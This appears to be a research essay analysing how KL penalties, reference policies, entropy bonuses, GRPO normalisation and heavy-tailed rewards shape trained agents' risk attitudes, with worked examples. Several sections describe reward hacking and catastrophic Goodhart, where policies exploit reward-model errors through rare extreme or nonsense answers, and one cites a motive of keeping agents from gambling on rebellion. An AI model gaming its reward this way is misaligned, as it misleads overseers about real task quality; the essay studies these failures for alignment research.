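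A similar formula applies when the designer is unsure of the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution over scores. The KL-penalised objective then uses an effective reward of

±β log E[exp(±r/β)]

The plus signs come from a Bayesian reading of the problem, and the minus signs from a robust reading, which guards against the worst plausible distribution of scores. At β = 1, an answer whose correct score is equally likely to be 1 or −1 has a value of +0.43 on the Bayesian reading and −0.43 on the robust one, the same values as the fair bet earlier. The same penalty can therefore make an agent seek or avoid answers whose correct scores are uncertain.

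Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version. They show that it includes three existing ways to combine the scores of several reward models. A very large β gives the average score, a very small β gives the lowest score, and stopping the expansion after the variance term gives the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

### Inherited habits

Suppose the reference policy takes the jackpot gamble only 10 per cent of the time when the alternative is a certain reward of 1. The gamble's average reward is 0.5 higher, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of gambling by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.65:9, and the trained policy takes the gamble about 15 per cent of the time (own calculation).

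An observer who knew β but assumed a uniform reference policy would wrongly conclude from the agent's odds of gambling that it values the gamble at 1.70 less than the sure payoff, although the gamble's average payoff is 0.5 higher. The difference of about 2.2 equals β log 9, where 9 is the reference policy's odds against gambling. It looks like a risk premium, but it would be the same if the gamble involved no chance (own calculation).

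The table shows how the effect depends on the reference policy and on β, with negative premiums indicating apparent risk-seeking (own calculation).

| Reference policy gambles | Trained policy, β = 1 | Apparent premium, β = 1 | Trained policy, β = 0.1 | Apparent premium, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.60 | 60.0% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 2.20 | 94.3% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 0 | 99.3% | 0 |
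| 90% | 93.7% | −2.20 | 99.9% | −0.22 |

With a reference policy that gambles 10 per cent of the time, the inferred certainty equivalent of the jackpot gamble is −0.70 at β = 1. A careful observer might notice that this is wrong, because the gamble's worst payoff is 0 and no agent that prefers more reward to less could value it below that.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the same distortion in terms of people's preferences. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and a reward difference of 0.5 between two answers predicts that about 62 per cent of people will prefer the better one. At β = 1, the trained model matches that share only if the reference model chose both answers equally often; if the reference model chose the better answer less than half the time, the trained model chooses it less than 62 per cent of the time. Replacing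 the KL divergence with other common measures of divergence does not remove this bias, because it comes from having a reference model at all.

None of the papers discussed here compares how often a language model gambles before and after training, so the inherited risk habit is a prediction from the formula. Other kinds of bias do seem to persist. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the reference model as the prior in a form of Bayesian inference. In its example, a model's confident tone and correct answers go together, so the reward model learns to reward confidence and training reinforces that tone.

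An observer with access to the reference policy can correct for its tendencies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, gives the reward implied by a trained policy as β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant. In the example, this is 0.44 for the gamble and −0.06 for the sure option, and the gap of 0.5 matches the true difference in reward (own calculation). According to the review, the implied reward is undefined where the reference probability is 0 and poorly calibrated where it is small. If the reference policy gambles 1 per cent of the time, an observer who can only watch its choices has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no gamble in 100 trials (own calculation).

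### Mixing and tempering the reference

A designer who dislikes the reference policy's tendencies can change the reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that using a single reference model biases training towards that model's quirks, and derives the best policy under a weighted sum of penalties for leaving several reference models. The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the models' probabilities after raising each to the power of its model's weight.

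With equal weights, combining a model that gambles 10 per cent of the time with one that gambles 90 per cent of the time gives a reference that gambles half the time. If the second model instead gambles half the time, the reference gambles 25 per cent of the time, less than the models' ordinary average of 30 per cent. If either model never gambles, neither does the reference, because a probability of 0 makes the product 0 (own calculation).

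*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adjusts a single reference instead. It "tempers" the reference by raising its probabilities to a power α, then "tilts" it towards high rewards in the usual way. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary penalty, α = 0 makes the reference uniform, and a negative α favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The table applies this method to the reference policy that takes the jackpot gamble 10 per cent of the time, with a penalty strength of 1 (own calculation).

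| Power α | Trained policy gambles | Apparent risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 93.7% | −2.20 |
| 0 | 62.2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 15.5% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.39 |

The rewards are identical in every row. Tempering can therefore turn an agent that looks strongly risk-averse into one that looks strongly risk-seeking.

Wang and colleagues aimed instead to reduce reward hacking, where a model scores well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers want. They set the weights of the reference model and the reward model using a small number of questions with known answers. If the reward model is misleading enough, its weight can become negative. They report that this method made models more robust to flawed rewards in visual question answering and mathematics without harming performance.

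The visual task limited the model to answering with one of five letters, and a uniform reference is harmless with so few options. In free text, setting α = 0 would make a string of gibberish as likely as a sentence before the reward is applied. A designer therefore could not temper whole answers to remove a gambling habit without also changing the model's other habits.

Their method can also pool several models, but pooling helps less when the models share errors. In their simplified analysis of yes-or-no questions, pooling four models that are each right 84 per cent of the time gives 98 per cent accuracy if their scores are independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the four models reach 90 per cent, and no number of such models can exceed 92 per cent (own calculation from their formula). If language models have learned the same reluctance to gamble from similar text, pooling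 them will not remove it.

### Rare errors with huge rewards

The penalty is meant to limit the damage from mistakes in the reward model, but whether it can depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, E_ref[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β, and the formula for the best policy no longer works.

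Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The new policy makes an extreme reward slightly more likely and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. In the table's example, the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of a reward above t, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t (own calculation).

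| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 |

If rewards followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

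Each answer has a fixed score, so the only randomness comes from the new policy's choice of answer. The policy still resembles a jackpot gamble, because all of its extra reward comes from very rare answers. If those answers score high only because the reward model is wrong, they may be no better than the answers the policy gave before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

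They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average quality of answers without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores eventually selects middling answers, because only errors can produce the very highest scores.

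Their tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve, though one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If a policy gave the best text from this search in 1 per cent of its answers, its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 13.35, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare extreme scores.

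The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, a method some engineers use. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and it may sacrifice quality to do so.

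### Bounded rewards and stricter penalties

Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn against it where the true rewards are heavy-tailed. A share-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care how large a huge gain or loss is. If an engineer clips rewards to between −10 and 10, the good gamble (the one with the jackpot) averages 0.1 and the bad gamble (the one with rare large losses) averages 1.88. The agent then chooses a sure 1 over the good gamble, but chooses the bad gamble over a sure 1 (own calculation).

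Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead change the penalty to the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence, and higher orders penalize large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. For the three policies in the table above, the KL divergence falls towards 0 as the exploit becomes rarer, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 16.1 to 20.7 (own calculation).

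Limiting this divergence provably limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. At order 2, the best policy weights each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so the weight no longer grows exponentially with reward. Unlike the best policy under a KL penalty, it can give no weight to answers below the threshold. In a choice between two options, it may therefore never choose the one with the lower average reward.

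To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO. Their reward model's scores did not have heavy tails, so they created heavy tails by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the signs. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off.

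A second experiment used naturally occurring errors in a published reward model. A language model learned to exploit them by writing token sequences that were often nonsense. With the KL penalty, scores from the published reward model kept rising, while scores from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both sets of scores levelled off.

Part of the improvement may come from the penalty being stronger rather than better shaped. The Rényi divergence between two policies never falls as the order increases, and Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, so for the same change in policy, a higher order gave a penalty at least as large. Testing the KL penalty with larger values of β would help to separate the two explanations. Both experiments also used another reward model in place of human judgement.

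## Can the reward function alone tell you how a trained agent will treat risk?

With the same rewards and penalty strength, an agent may take the jackpot gamble less than 2 per cent of the time or 94 per cent of the time, depending on its reference policy. Nobody could predict either figure from the reward function alone. An observer who sees an agent refuse a gamble also can't tell from the refusal whether the reward or the learner caused it.

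### Two agents that make the same choices

It is possible to build two agents that agree about every gamble for different reasons. Agent A is an ordinary learner that averages its rewards, but its designer has bent the reward. For a payoff of x it receives

u(x) = (1 − exp(−0.01x)) / 0.01

Agent B receives the payoff itself as its reward, and its learning rule is bent instead. It uses a method from *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which applies a utility function to the learner's error (the gap between the target and the current estimate) and leaves the reward alone. With η as the step size, the update is

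V ← V + η × u(x − V)

B's estimate V settles where the average of u(x − V) is zero, which for this u is exactly the exponential certainty equivalent. In the jackpot gamble, that value is 0.78. A jackpot is 149.2 above the estimate, but u reduces this difference to 77.5, so the frequent misses keep the estimate below 1 (own calculation).

| | Reward for a payoff of x | Learning rule | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure 1 |
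|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | u(x) | plain average | 0.777 | 0.995 |
| Agent B | x | bent errors | 0.780 | 1 |

Both agents refuse the gamble. They also agree on every other choice between single gambles, because A's average reward always equals u applied to B's estimate, and u preserves order (own calculation).

A and B can have different preferences in a task with several steps. Given a choice between 100 at once and two payments of 50, B is indifferent, but A prefers the two payments, which give it a total reward of 78.7 instead of 63.2. The designer could remove this difference by giving A its reward only at the end and applying u to the total payment. The two agents would then have the same preferences in any task that ends and has no discounting (own calculation).

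B's reward function is perfectly neutral about risk. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from that function would expect it to gamble.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of this result. It dealt with how a machine might infer people's goals from their behaviour. In the paper, the "planner" is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward, produces that policy.

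Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So without assumptions about the planner, neither the policy nor the reward restricts what the other could be.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they show that this doesn't help. Applied to an agent that refuses the jackpot gamble, three of the simplest explanations are:

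- The agent refuses whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0.
- The agent maximises its immediate reward, which is 1 for refusing and 0 for gambling.
- The agent minimises its immediate reward, which is −1 for refusing and 0 for gambling.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, so no compatible explanation can be much shorter. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer cannot use simplicity even to tell a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that an explanation people would find reasonable must be longer, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what rational behaviour looks like, which no amount of observation can supply.

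Unlike someone watching a stranger, an engineer who trains an agent wrote the learning algorithm and can look up the batch size, the temperature and the reference policy. Knowing these details rules out nearly all of the planners in the theorem, but they are part of the training setup, not the reward function.

### What remains hidden when the planner is known

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the reward function each kind of data reveals if the observer has unlimited data and knows that the agent maximises its average reward perfectly.

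One of the hidden changes is especially relevant to risk. In their setting, the reward can depend on what happens after an action, so a designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another. As long as the average reward for each action stays the same, the values of all actions do too. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It does not affect optimal policies or policies trained with the usual entropy bonus, so you cannot tell from such an agent's choices whether a lever pays 150 one time in 100 or always pays 1.5.

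The hidden difference matters once the odds change. These three reward functions all explain the same behaviour towards the jackpot lever (own calculation).

| Reward for a miss | Reward for a jackpot | Average if jackpots are 1 in 100 | Average if jackpots are 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | −97.5 | 1.5 | −47.5 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can imply any average reward. The result requires a reward that can vary with the outcome, because a reward that depends only on the situation and the action cannot be redistributed among outcomes.

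If people compare outcomes without ever making mistakes, their answers may show only how they rank the outcomes, for example that 150 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 0. Both the plain payoff and its square root fit that ranking, but an agent maximising the expected payoff would take the jackpot gamble, while one maximising the expected square root would take the sure 1. People make more mistakes when two outcomes are closer in value, so an observer can use the error rate to estimate the gap, but only with the right model of those mistakes.

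If people choose by average reward, their choices between gambles determine the reward function up to its scale and zero point. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that methods that assume this can confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertainty. The paper uses a formula from psychology in which people treat a probability p as exp(−(−log p)^γ), which exaggerates the chance of rare events when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.65, a 1 per cent chance counts as 6.7 per cent, so someone who values money in proportion to its amount would value the jackpot gamble, a 1 per cent chance of 150, at about 10.1. An algorithm that assumed this person weighs probabilities correctly would infer that 150 is worth about 1,010 to them (own calculation).

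### How inverse reinforcement learning misreads gambles

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from demonstrations. A popular form, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why this assumption works when the outcome of each action is certain but fails when outcomes depend on chance.

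Multiplying that exponential by the probabilities of the chance events extends the formula to chance events, but it assumes that the agent can make good luck more likely by accepting a penalty, as in the exact-inference version of the entropy bonus. In Gleave and Toyer's example, an agent can take a longer path that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a trap otherwise. The goal gives a reward of 1 and the trap −100. The formula subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, from the goal's reward for assuming that the shortcut will succeed. If reaching the goal a step later multiplies its reward by a discount factor below 0.31, the formula predicts that the agent will usually take the shortcut, even though its average reward is −49.5 (own calculation).

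The same error distorts the rewards that an algorithm infers with this formula. Suppose an agent has an ordinary entropy bonus, a temperature of 1 and a reward equal to the payoff. It chooses the jackpot gamble over the sure 1 about 62 per cent of the time. An observer assumes that the reward is the payoff times some number w, and estimates w from unlimited demonstrations. The correct value is 1, but the formula gives about 0.0005. Under the formula, an agent with a strong interest in money would win the jackpot in more than 1 in 100 plays, so the ordinary rate of jackpots implies that the agent is nearly indifferent to money. The fitted model predicts that the agent gambles only 50 per cent of the time (own calculation).

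The correction is to count only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what it knew when it made them. Gleave and Toyer call this maximum causal entropy, and it gives the right w here. They note that guided cost learning, a method for complex environments, still uses the version that ignores chance. They also note that many results about a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, hold only in environments without chance.

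The correction also assumes that the demonstrator is neutral about outcome risk. If it were applied to agent B's refusal of the jackpot gamble, the refusal could only be attributed to the reward, so the inferred agent would resemble agent A.

### Are the extra terms just more reward?

One could object that an entropy bonus or a penalty for deviating from a reference policy is part of the reward, so a complete reward function would predict the agent's behaviour.

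An entropy bonus cannot be expressed as part of the environment's reward, because that reward is a fixed function of situations and actions, while the bonus also depends on the policy. With a temperature of 1, an agent that gambles half the time receives a bonus of 0.69 whenever it gambles. If it comes to gamble 99 per cent of the time, it receives 0.01 for the same action in the same situation (own calculation).

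The objection is half right about the reference policy. The KL penalty for taking action a can be written as

−β log π(a) + β log π_ref(a)

The first part is an entropy bonus. The second does not depend on the policy being trained, so it could be an ordinary reward. If the reference policy gambles 10 per cent of the time and β = 1, the second part is −2.30 for gambling and −0.11 for refusing. The gap of 2.20 equals the apparent risk premium that the agent inherits (own calculation). A designer could therefore produce the inherited habit by subtracting 2.20 from the reward for each gamble. But someone who knew only the environment's reward would not know about this penalty.

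Other effects can't be written as a change to the reward. When GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, the credit an answer gets for a rare, large reward depends on what the other answers in the group earned. The effects of early luck, clipping and Q-learning's overestimates depend on the history of training, so two runs with the same total objective can end with different policies.

### Does enough training remove the effects?

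"Enough training" may mean more updates or more data behind each update, and some of the effects respond to only one of these. The table sorts the effects accordingly, assuming the options have different average rewards.

| Source of the risk attitude | Do more updates remove it? | What else can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest noisy estimate | Yes, if the agent keeps playing every option | More plays of each option before choosing |
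| Q-learning's maximum | Yes with a table and suitably shrinking steps; not reliably with constant steps or a neural network | Separate estimates for choosing and valuing |
| Early bad luck | In theory for ε-greedy and the plain policy gradient, though it may take far too long | A better baseline or forced exploration |
| Dividing rewards by their spread | No | Larger groups |
| Clipping | No, while updates keep reaching the limits | Larger batches or smaller steps |
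| Entropy bonus | No | A lower temperature |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | No | A weaker penalty or another reference |

The first three effects come from errors, which more data can correct. The other four distort the target that updates move the agent toward on average, so more updates of the same kind only bring the agent closer to that target.

*SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models on multi-turn conversations, gives a theorem about GRPO that supports this distinction. GRPO's average update equals the correct one, apart from a change of scale and an error proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. The error does not depend on the number of updates. The theorem does not give the required group size, which was roughly 800 for the jackpot gamble.

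When averages are exactly equal, even the first three effects may persist, as ε-greedy's aversion to the fair bet does.

### Would a flawless optimiser follow the reward?

By definition, an agent that perfectly maximises average reward would take the jackpot gamble. One could therefore see every effect in the table as a defect that better training will remove, which would leave the reward function as the best guide to how advanced agents treat risk.

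Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training produces such an optimiser. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that tend to precede it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about putting rubbish in bins, and not about pressing the button that delivers the reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, and he expects few trained agents to meet that definition. He later limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn without a model of their environment.

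Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these proofs require the agent to try everything, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This objection is especially strong for gambles, because an agent would have to survive ruin many times to estimate the average payoff of a bet that could ruin it.

In the first comment under the essay, a critic points out that engineers typically use gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward. If an agent understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward should earn more than pursuing the task for its own sake, so training may favour that way of choosing. Another reply is that a simple training method can produce a sophisticated learner. For example, a network with a memory that trains on many games in which the better lever sometimes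 changes can learn to switch levers after a few low rewards, even when its parameters no longer change. This looks very much like pursuing reward. Turner allows that some algorithm might produce reward optimisers, and he had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which have read about reward before they receive any.

In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx takes a position between these views for natural agents. On this account, the mind estimates and pursues a deeper quantity, "basic value". Pleasure and similar signals are evidence about that quantity, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance.

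The debate about what agents pursue settles less about how they treat risk than it might seem to. An agent could pursue reward above everything else and still prefer a sure 1 to the jackpot gamble, because wanting reward is different from wanting the highest average reward. Delétang and colleagues' supposedly risk-neutral agent, for example, adapted to the payoffs of each new game but was still slightly risk-averse. An agent could also care only about rubbish and be neutral about gambles over rubbish. Even if the critics are right about what agents pursue, someone would still have to measure how they treat risk.

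### Experiments that separate the causes

An experimenter can extend the fixed-reward test to distinguish the causes by retraining the agent with one setting changed at a time. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) includes a good set of test choices. A language model can keep its money or invest it in one of three options, which offer a 10 per cent chance of getting back 9 times the stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, or a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10 per cent of the stake on average, but their standard deviations are 2.7, 1.6 and 0.9 times the stake (own calculation).

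The table gives predictions for an agent that refuses the jackpot gamble or, in one case, is drawn to a room with many levers (own calculation).

| Change | Cause under test | Prediction if that cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Pay each option's average reward on every play | Any response to spread in the reward | The agent starts to gamble |
| Raise the group size from 8 to 1,000 | Division by the spread | The average push reverses and favours the gamble |
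| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to above 1.53 | Clipping, in batches with 32 plays of the gamble | The average push reverses and favours the gamble |
| Halve the penalty β | The reference policy | The apparent risk premium halves |
| Lower the temperature below 0.43 | The entropy bonus | The agent usually takes a sure 1 over a room of ten worthless levers |
| Repeat training with new random seeds | Early luck | Some runs gamble and others refuse |

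The first change is an S′-redistribution, which a risk-neutral agent maximising average reward would ignore. If the agent still refuses the gamble after the experimenter has removed all the noise, the spread in reward isn't the reason. The reason may be the reference policy, or a curved reward like agent A's, which gave the gamble a lower average than the sure option from the start.

The penalty β allows a more precise test. Under the formula for the best penalised policy,

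log odds of gambling = (reward gap)/β + log odds under the reference policy

An experimenter who trains agents at several values of β can plot the log odds of gambling against 1/β. The slope gives the difference in value between the options, and the intercept gives the tendency inherited from the reference policy. If the reference policy gambles 10 per cent of the time, the trained agent's log odds are −1.70 at β = 1 and 2.80 at β = 0.1. The slope is therefore 0.5, which is the true difference in average reward, and the intercept is −2.20. If the designer had used a curved reward, as for agent A, the slope would be −0.22 (own calculation). The test assumes that training gets close to the best penalised policy, and a curved line would suggest that it has not.

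Changing one setting can affect several causes at once. For example, a larger batch weakens the distortions from division and clipping and also reduces the role of luck. To separate these effects, the experimenter would need to vary the batch size with each of the other features switched on and off. If the number of updates stays fixed, a larger batch also gives the agent more data, so a fair comparison needs another condition with the same total amount of data.

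### Tests on language models

A limited search found no experiment that trains language models on the same reward with different reinforcement learning algorithms and then compares their choices between gambles. Delétang and colleagues made this comparison for small lever-pulling agents. Studies of language models usually vary the model or the training data instead.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from their investment choices. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect, but their preferences changed between prompts that should have been equivalent. The relative appeal of two options also depended on which other options were available, which violates a standard consistency condition. Researchers would have to distinguish any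 effect of a training algorithm from these effects of wording.

Comparing successive versions of a product does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm either, because the versions differ in many other ways. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled more than GPT-4o, which gambled more than GPT-4, but the fitted measure of risk aversion did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.074). The newer models weighted losses less heavily relative to gains, which can increase gambling without changing how a model treats the spread of outcomes.

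*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful, honest or all three. The table shows the average amount each model invested when prompted to be risk-loving or risk-averse.

| Model | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.16 | 5.52 |
| Harmless | 5.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The model trained on all three qualities invested little even when told to love risk. Training without any mention of gambles can evidently change how a model treats them, but these versions differ in their training data, so comparing them reveals little about algorithms. The results also varied with the stakes. When the sums were 50 times larger, the harmless model invested 237 if told to be risk-loving and 223 if told to be risk-averse.

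*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) deliberately trained models towards particular risk attitudes, each defined by a utility function. It used two methods: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both worked, but the exponential utility was harder to teach with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO matched it markedly better, so the training method affected the result even when the target was the same.

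Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They want AI agents to be risk-averse because, if an agent's goals turned out to conflict with people's, it might then accept a modest sure payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. Their target is the exponential utility with α = 0.01 per dollar, the same as for agents A and B. An agent with this utility values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it should take a sure $40 over that bet. But it should take a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

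They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models in four ways. Three methods used examples in the same format as the test, a menu of options with stated probabilities. The first trained the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers, the second did the same but replaced 300 of the questions with exact ties, and the third used DPO on 600 pairs. In the fourth method, the teacher was a copy of the model with a description of a risk-averse character in its prompt. The student answered open-ended questions without the description and learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

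The researchers then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or asking the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained student chose the correct option in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, averaged over four kinds of test, while the other methods scored between 46 and 57 per cent. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better.

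The "best" student was the top scorer of twelve, so its score may be partly luck. If the researchers selected it on the same questions used to score it, luck would add roughly 3 percentage points, far less than the gap (own calculation).

The four methods also failed in opposite directions, although they had the same target. When the models trained on menus had to divide a budget freely instead, they often put everything into the gamble. The larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested how risk-averse it was. But the methods differed in their training data as well as their algorithms, and none of them was reinforcement learning on a fixed reward from an environment.

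The closest match to that design is *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which measures forecasts instead of gambles. A model states the probability of an uncertain event and receives a reward that is highest on average when it states the true probability. One such reward is minus the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The paper shows that dividing by the spread biases GRPO's advantages and makes the model overconfident, whereas RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, gives the correct advantages.

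Suppose the event happens 80 per cent of the time, and the forecasts in each group are close together and are scored against the same outcome. When the event happens, higher forecasts earn slightly more. When it does not, they lose much more, which keeps an ordinary learner at 80 per cent. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards makes every group push the forecast with equal force. Four groups in five push it up and one pushes it down, so it rises towards 100 per cent (own calculation).

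Each forecast is also a gamble over reward. If an event happens four times in five, a forecast of 80 per cent earns −0.04 when it happens and −0.64 when it doesn't, an average of −0.16. A forecast of 100 per cent earns 0 or −1, an average of −0.20 with a wider spread (own calculation). By moving towards certainty, the model takes a worse and riskier bet because the large loss is the less common outcome, as expected from how GRPO treats rare losses.
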